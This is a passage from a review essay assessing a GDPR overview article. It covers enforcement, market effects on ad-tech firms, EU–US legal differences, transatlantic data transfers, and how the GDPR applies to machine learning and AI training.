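Hoofnagle and colleagues expected the regulators' workload to limit enforcement. Their summary of a regulator's tasks has 22 entries, from advising parliaments to approving codes of conduct. Regulators must also deal with every complaint, while the US Federal Trade Commission can choose its cases. They described the regulators as understaffed and thought that only "the most focused" would become aggressive enforcers.

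In January 2025 noyb calculated from the regulators' own statistics that about 1.3% of their cases between 2018 and 2023 had ended in a fine. noyb files complaints and wants more enforcement, so it has an interest in presenting a low figure as alarming. Some complaints have no merit, and a regulator may settle others by getting a company to answer a letter or delete a record. The authors' theory predicts a low share of fines, but regulators with plenty of staff might also fine rarely.

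Slow cases are similarly ambiguous. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2021) took from December 2018 to September 2021 to decide whether WhatsApp had told people enough about its use of their data, which seems long for a question about the wording and content of privacy information. But it also had to send a draft decision to the other national regulators concerned, and a company facing a large fine has a strong incentive to contest each step, so more staff would shorten only part of the process.

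### First parties, third parties and Google

The article's main economic forecast was that first parties would gain and third parties would lose. A shop can explain its use of data to its customers and often needs the data to serve them, while an advertising network they have never heard of has neither advantage. The authors also thought the existing market was bad for publishers, citing an estimate that they kept only $0.40 of each dollar spent on online advertising.

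Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected third parties to have trouble informing people and justifying their use of data. Some decisions fit this forecast. In 2025 the Dutch regulator fined a credit reference agency €2.7 million for using data from sources such as telecom and energy companies without properly informing the people concerned. The agency claimed a legitimate interest, but the regulator found that it had not shown why it needed some of the data.

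First parties have had trouble too, above all with advertising. Amazon could not rely on legitimate interests to target its customers, despite its direct relationship with them. Publishers may also depend on advertising that the GDPR makes difficult, even when they know their readers well. An Austrian court rejected the choice the newspaper *Der Standard* gave its readers between paying for a subscription and consenting to extensive data use for advertising. The court found the consent invalid because readers could not accept some purposes and refuse others, and it treated the almost universal acceptance rate as a sign of pressure.

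Economists have compared websites before and after May 2018 to study who gained customers or revenue, which these rulings cannot show. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside technology firms that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after the GDPR became enforceable, websites' use of these firms fell by 15% for EU visitors. Websites were more likely to drop small firms than large ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, and the relative shares of Google and Facebook grew. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, although an effect persisted among advertising firms.

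Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. They found that websites cut their connections to outside firms, and that Google lost less than its rivals and gained market share in advertising and analytics. Websites that the GDPR did not cover made cuts as well. The law seems to have affected them too, which makes them a poor comparison group.

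Both studies support the prediction that third parties would suffer, at least for a while. They give less support to the idea that power would shift to first parties, because Google, the largest third party, became relatively stronger. Google fits both of the article's categories, since it deals directly with people who use its search engine and phones and also collects data through other companies' websites. A website owner worried about fines might keep Google and drop a small supplier because Google has more lawyers, or because its tools are harder to replace. The data on which suppliers remained do not show which of these reasons applied.

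Evidence on first parties' own business supports the forecast less. *Regulating Privacy Online* (Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver, 2024) used records from Adobe's analytics service for 1,084 online firms. It compared the change in 2018 with the same firms' results a year earlier and found that recorded page views and online sales from EU users fell by about 12%. Part of this fall reflects missing data, because visitors who refuse tracking disappear from the records even if they still buy something. The rest would be a real loss of business, for instance because firms could no longer target their marketing as well. Neither explanation suggests that first parties gained in the short run, but online sales differ from the advertising income that publishers hoped to recover.

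The authors also thought the GDPR might make room for "infomediaries", companies that broker personal data on behalf of the data subject. They reasoned that under a permissive law, buying data from third parties is cheaper than asking people for it, and that stricter rules would remove this advantage. In 2022 the EU adopted the Data Governance Act, which regulates such intermediaries, including services that help people exercise their GDPR rights. Infomediaries therefore exist as a legal category, but this does not show that many people use them or that they are profitable.

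## The comparison of EU and US law, and its use in debates about AI

Hoofnagle and colleagues make their comparison with American law in passing, wherever a US reader might misunderstand a European rule. Collected in one place, the main differences are these:

| | United States | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A company may use personal data unless a law forbids it. | The law regulates every use, and each use needs a legal ground. |
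| Scope | Separate laws cover sectors such as credit reporting. Consumer protection law covers the rest. | One general law covers most businesses and public bodies. |
| Consent | "Notice and choice": the company publishes a privacy policy, and using the service counts as agreeing. | Consent must meet strict conditions and is only one of six grounds. |
| Free speech | It generally prevails over privacy. | It has equal weight with privacy. |
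| Regulator | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) selects its cases. | Data protection authorities must hear complaints. |
| Lawsuits | Rules on who may sue block many privacy claims. | People have a right to a judicial remedy. |
| Criminal records | Arrest records are public, and companies trade in them. | Only an official authority may control a full register of convictions. |

EU data protection law has a constitutional basis in the Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, which lists the protection of personal data as a right separate from privacy. Jones and Kaminski (2020), in *An American's Guide to the GDPR*, explain that this is unfamiliar to American lawyers because the US Bill of Rights restricts the government, while the Charter also gives people rights to protection by the state. These rights are not absolute, because courts weigh them against each other. Companies must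 sometimes weigh them too, for instance when they rely on legitimate interests.

The difference in scope matters most for companies that have no direct dealings with the people whose data they hold. The FTC acts against deceptive and unfair practices, such as breaking a promise in a privacy policy. A data broker that bought someone's details has usually made no promises to that person. Jones and Kaminski conclude that US protection mostly depends on a customer relationship, whereas European protection still applies when the data passes to another company.

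Their example of two French schools shows how strict the European requirements for consent can be. The schools, in Nice and Marseille, planned to test facial recognition at their gates, and students or their guardians were to sign a consent form. In February 2020 a court in Marseille held that a signature was not enough for such sensitive data. It also found that the regional government had not explained why a less intrusive check would fail, an issue that would have remained even with valid consent.

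On free speech, the article relies on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law as a restriction on speech. The law had restricted the sale and use of records showing which drugs each doctor prescribed, when the purpose was to market drugs. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius fear that such reasoning, applied to the GDPR, would undo many of its protections. But the Court objected partly because Vermont had singled out marketers while letting others use the same records, and it suggested that a law allowing disclosure only in a few justified cases would be easier to defend. A general law like the GDPR might therefore survive better than the article implies. Jones and Kaminski add that much of data protection increases the flow of information, since it gives people access to what companies and governments hold on them.

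Equal weight also leaves room for disagreement within Europe. The article notes that the Netherlands tends to favour free expression more than Spain does, and predicts more rulings on how to balance it with privacy. One came in September 2019, after France's regulator ordered Google to remove certain search results worldwide. The Court of Justice held that EU law did not require removal outside the EU, but left national authorities free to order it in some cases.

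### American roots

The article also tells Americans that much of the GDPR should look familiar. A US government committee set out the fair information practices behind it in 1973, and Congress wrote them into the Privacy Act of 1974, which binds federal agencies. American sectoral laws contain many of the same ideas:

- Credit reporting law limits what companies may use a credit report for and lets people correct errors.
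- Cable and satellite companies must let subscribers see their data.
- The law on video rental records requires companies to delete old records.
- Communications laws restrict the collection, use and sale of customers' data.

Hoofnagle and colleagues use these laws to explain rights that Americans find odd. They compare the right to restrict processing with a consumer's right to have a disputed item taken off a credit report while the bureau checks it. They say critics mock the right to erasure even though it has many American precedents, including the general principle that a business should keep data only as long as it needs them. They also find weaker versions of GDPR protections in the FTC's settlements with companies.

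The claim is convincing for the principles, but they were not exclusively American even at the start. The German state of Hesse passed a data protection act in 1970, and Sweden passed the first national one in 1973. A British committee was working on similar principles at about the same time. According to the article's footnotes, the rule on automated decisions comes from French law. The GDPR's general scope and independent regulators, which make it strict in practice, have no close American model. The shared roots show that Americans could accept these principles in some sectors, but not that they would accept them everywhere.

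### California and the other states

The United States has since moved towards general privacy laws state by state. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (March 2025) reported that there was still no general federal law, only sectoral rights and "a handful of state laws modeled on aspects of the GDPR". California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in 2018, a month after the GDPR began to apply, and roughly twenty states now have broad privacy laws.

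Whether Europe inspired the US state privacy laws is disputed. Kaminski, Anupam Chander and William McGeveran argue in *Catalyzing Privacy Law* that California was the catalyst and that its law is fundamentally American, not a diluted GDPR. The timing fits their argument, because many states began considering bills after California acted, whereas the EU's 1995 Directive had prompted no such wave in over two decades. The wording of later laws suggests some European influence. Virginia's 2021 law, which many states followed, uses the European terms "controller" and "processor" and requires assessments of risky processing. But it generally keeps the American default of letting companies use ordinary personal data for advertising until the person opts out.

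Jones and Kaminski suggest how both could be true. They think the GDPR's main practical effect outside the EU is on companies' internal procedures. A company that has already paid for compliance has a reason to support laws that impose similar costs on its competitors. On this account, the GDPR made companies more willing to accept a law, and California gave other legislatures a reason to write one. This mechanism is plausible, but testing it would require evidence of what companies asked legislators for.

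California's rules on automated decisions, which companies must follow from January 2027, allow a closer comparison of EU and US law. They cover technology that replaces human decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, lending, education and healthcare. If a company wants software to decide which job applicants to reject, it needs a valid exception under Article 22 of the GDPR. In California, the company may use the software but must tell applicants beforehand and explain the logic on request. It must also let them opt out unless an exception applies, such as when they can appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

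The two systems treat token human involvement in much the same way. To stay outside California's rules, a company needs a reviewer who understands the software's output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. European regulators set a similar standard in 2018. The remaining difference is that California permits the automated decision by default and lets the individual opt out.

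Maryland has gone further on ordinary data use. Its law, which took effect in October 2025 and applies to data processing from April 2026, limits collection to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide the product or service a consumer requests. This is close to the GDPR's data minimisation, and it departs from notice and choice because a company can't avoid this limit by disclosing more in its privacy policy. The article's sharp contrast between EU and US law therefore still describes federal law well, but not the law of every state.

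### Data transfers after Privacy Shield

The differences matter most directly when a company sends personal data from Europe to the United States. The GDPR permits this if the European Commission has found the destination's protection adequate, or if the company provides safeguards such as standard contract clauses. The Commission never found US protection adequate in general, but it accepted schemes under which American companies promised to follow European-style principles.

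The Court of Justice struck down the first scheme, Safe Harbor, in 2015, after a complaint by Max Schrems. Hoofnagle and colleagues expected its successor, Privacy Shield, to remain most US businesses' preferred mechanism "for the foreseeable future". The Court struck down Privacy Shield in July 2020, 17 months after the article appeared, in another case involving Schrems. Its reasons were the reach of US surveillance and the lack of judicial remedies for Europeans.

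Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius were more accurate about the underlying problem, warning that the Court's reasoning on Safe Harbor also threatened other ways of transferring data. In 2020 the Court upheld standard contract clauses in general, but Jones and Kaminski point out that its reasoning cast doubt on using them for transfers to the United States. A company that promises to protect data from its own staff and customers still cannot promise that an intelligence agency will not demand the data.

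A third scheme, the Data Privacy Framework, followed in July 2023, after the US government had limited surveillance and created a new body to review complaints. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the scheme. The EU's General Court rejected his challenge in September 2025, and he appealed to the Court of Justice. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius had thought it unlikely that the United States would adopt privacy rules good enough for an adequacy decision. The 2023 decision does find protection adequate, but only for companies that join the scheme, and it rests on executive action, not on a new general privacy law.

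### Why machine learning is a problem for the GDPR

Hoofnagle and colleagues write that the GDPR "lies in great tension with big data and machine learning business models". They add "at least in their current form", so they do not claim that the two are incompatible. They base this argument on purpose limitation and data minimisation.

Suppose a supermarket records purchases to award loyalty points, then trains a model on the records and discovers that certain shopping habits predict who will fail to repay a loan. It could not have named this purpose when it collected the data, because nobody knew the pattern existed. Naming a vague purpose such as "product development" would not have helped, because Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius say that the GDPR prohibits vague purposes. Data minimisation is a second obstacle, since the supermarket needs only the amount spent to calculate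 the points, but the model may learn more from a complete list of purchases kept for years. Hoofnagle and his co-authors say that the EU knew big data enthusiasts wanted to abolish purpose limitation, and kept it as a political choice.

Generative AI, which produces text or images, has made the problem larger. Its developers train models on vast collections of text, much of it copied from the web. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds the same two principles most often in tension with AI practice, because nobody specified training as a purpose when people supplied the data, and because the collections exceed what any single purpose requires.

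The main reply, made by Giovanni Sartor and Francesca Lagioia in a 2020 study for the European Parliament, is that the principles are more flexible than they look. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) cites the study as an early EU examination of whether the GDPR and AI are compatible. Sartor and Lagioia argued that purpose limitation allows reuse when the new purpose is compatible with the old one, and that a company can satisfy data minimisation partly by making data harder to link to individuals, so it need not always collect less. The GDPR also treats reuse for statistics and scientific research as compatible, provided there are safeguards.

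That exception is of limited help. According to the GDPR's recitals, statistical results should not be used to support decisions about particular people. The supermarket might be able to study how shopping habits relate to debt, but it could not use this exception to refuse a customer a loan. The reply therefore applies better to learning general patterns than to using them on individuals, which is how many of the business models in the article make money.

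Others think the rules are too strict. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that EU law treats any disclosure as a possible breach of privacy and that this caution puts European developers at a disadvantage. Its example is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that a model reveals little about any one person. With meaningful privacy settings, this technique can cut a model's accuracy by ten percentage points or more. This is a real loss, but the GDPR does not require differential privacy. It requires security appropriate to the risk and lets a company consider the cost of a measure.

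A different criticism is that the GDPR covers too little. *Regulating Online Algorithmic Pricing* (Li, 2025) compares EU and US law on websites that adjust prices to the customer. The GDPR applies if a shop uses cookies to follow an identifiable visitor. But Li argues that it might not apply if the shop sorts visitors into groups with similar tastes or circumstances, without identifying anyone, and charges each group a different price. Hoofnagle et al. stress how broad the definition of personal data is, yet a model can affect people through data about others like them. Li recommends that the EU borrow some of the flexibility of American sectoral rules, and that the United States adopt more general protection.

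### Training AI on personal data

Regulators have so far accommodated AI training within the existing rules. In an opinion adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board accepted that a developer may rely on legitimate interests to train an AI model, subject to a three-step test. The interest must be lawful and clearly stated, the processing must be necessary for it, and people's rights must not outweigh it.

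*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that developers in the EU rely on legitimate interests more often than any other legal ground for training. This fits the article's observation that lawyers were steering clients from consent to legitimate interests. A developer could hardly ask everyone mentioned on the web for consent, and would struggle to remove one person's influence from a finished model if that person withdrew consent. India's data protection act has no equivalent ground, so EU law is more permissive on this point.

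The same work adds a condition that the model itself must not contain personal data, but the Board treats that as a separate question. The GDPR does not apply to the use of a truly anonymous model. If someone could extract personal data from the model, the GDPR still applies, though the developer may still be able to rely on legitimate interests. If a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators can go as far as ordering the company to delete it.

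In May 2025 a higher court in Cologne applied the test to Meta, which planned to train AI on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users. A consumer organisation asked the court to stop the plan. The court refused, accepting that Meta had a legitimate interest and noting that users could object. These were urgent proceedings, so the ruling does not settle the question for Europe.

The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would write this approach into the GDPR. It would confirm that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest, while keeping the balancing test and giving people an unconditional right to object. It would also let developers leave residual sensitive data in place if removing it would take disproportionate effort, as long as they keep it out of the model's output.

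Even if the proposal becomes law, it will mainly settle which legal ground a developer can use. The article emphasises that the six principles also apply, and under them first parties may be worse off than it predicted. A developer that copies public web pages can name training as its purpose from the start, but the supermarket collected its records for another purpose, so it has to show that training is compatible with that purpose.

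### The AI Act

The EU also regulates AI directly through its AI Act of 2024, which applies whether or not a system uses personal data. The Act sorts systems by risk, bans some uses, and imposes duties on high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, legislators were unprepared for the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and then added separate rules for general-purpose AI.

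The Act supports the article's claim that EU policy prefers to keep people involved in decisions. It requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that a person can oversee them and disregard or override their output. Article 22 of the GDPR instead gives rights to the person affected by a decision.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Those for uses such as hiring and credit were due in August 2026 and now start in December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date has moved from August 2027 to August 2028. California's duties will therefore begin eleven months before the AI Act's duties for hiring software, although Article 22 of the GDPR already applies in Europe. Both the AI Act and California's rules cover decisions about employment, education and credit. The EU and California have each added rules on AI to a general law, the EU for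 particular uses and California for particular decisions.

### Citations and influence

The article by Hoofnagle and colleagues is widely cited, with 328 citations in Web of Science, a database of academic publications, according to a library record from November 2025. The citing works listed there include papers in law journals, at least ten papers in the engineering journal *IEEE Access*, and others in journals on gastroenterology, food safety and construction. Medical and engineering researchers who handle personal data need a reference for the GDPR, and a free, readable overview is convenient. Such citations show that the article is useful as a reference, but they are poor evidence that it changed anyone's argument.

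Jones and Kaminski provide the clearest example of closer use of the paper, citing it in ten of their 275 footnotes. They cite it for the points that consent is not the core of the GDPR, that people can withdraw consent, and that the law disfavours data brokers. They also cite it on the vagueness of the GDPR's text, the law's emphasis on how companies govern data, and European regulators' willingness to cooperate with companies that comply imperfectly.

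Several of these ideas had other sources. They also cite a 2016 article by McGeveran on the cooperative style of regulators, and their account of how the GDPR enlists companies in working out the rules builds on Kaminski's own research. They write that none of the existing overviews, including this article, had "squarely taken aim" at the greatest difficulties for American readers. That is a little harsh, since the article explains European rules through American equivalents, but their guide does give much more help with EU institutions and with finding and reading the relevant cases.

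Writers in the debate also use the authors' other work, separately from this article. Li, for example, uses a 2017 paper on price discrimination that Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote with Joost Poort, and a book on group privacy that van der Sloot co-edited. Later agreement with the article is not a sign of its influence. The Court of Justice reads Article 22 as a prohibition, as the authors did, but many scholars had read it that way before them. The article is a much-cited introduction that at least one other guide for Americans used in detail, but the evidence does not establish that it shaped court rulings, state privacy laws or the rules on AI.
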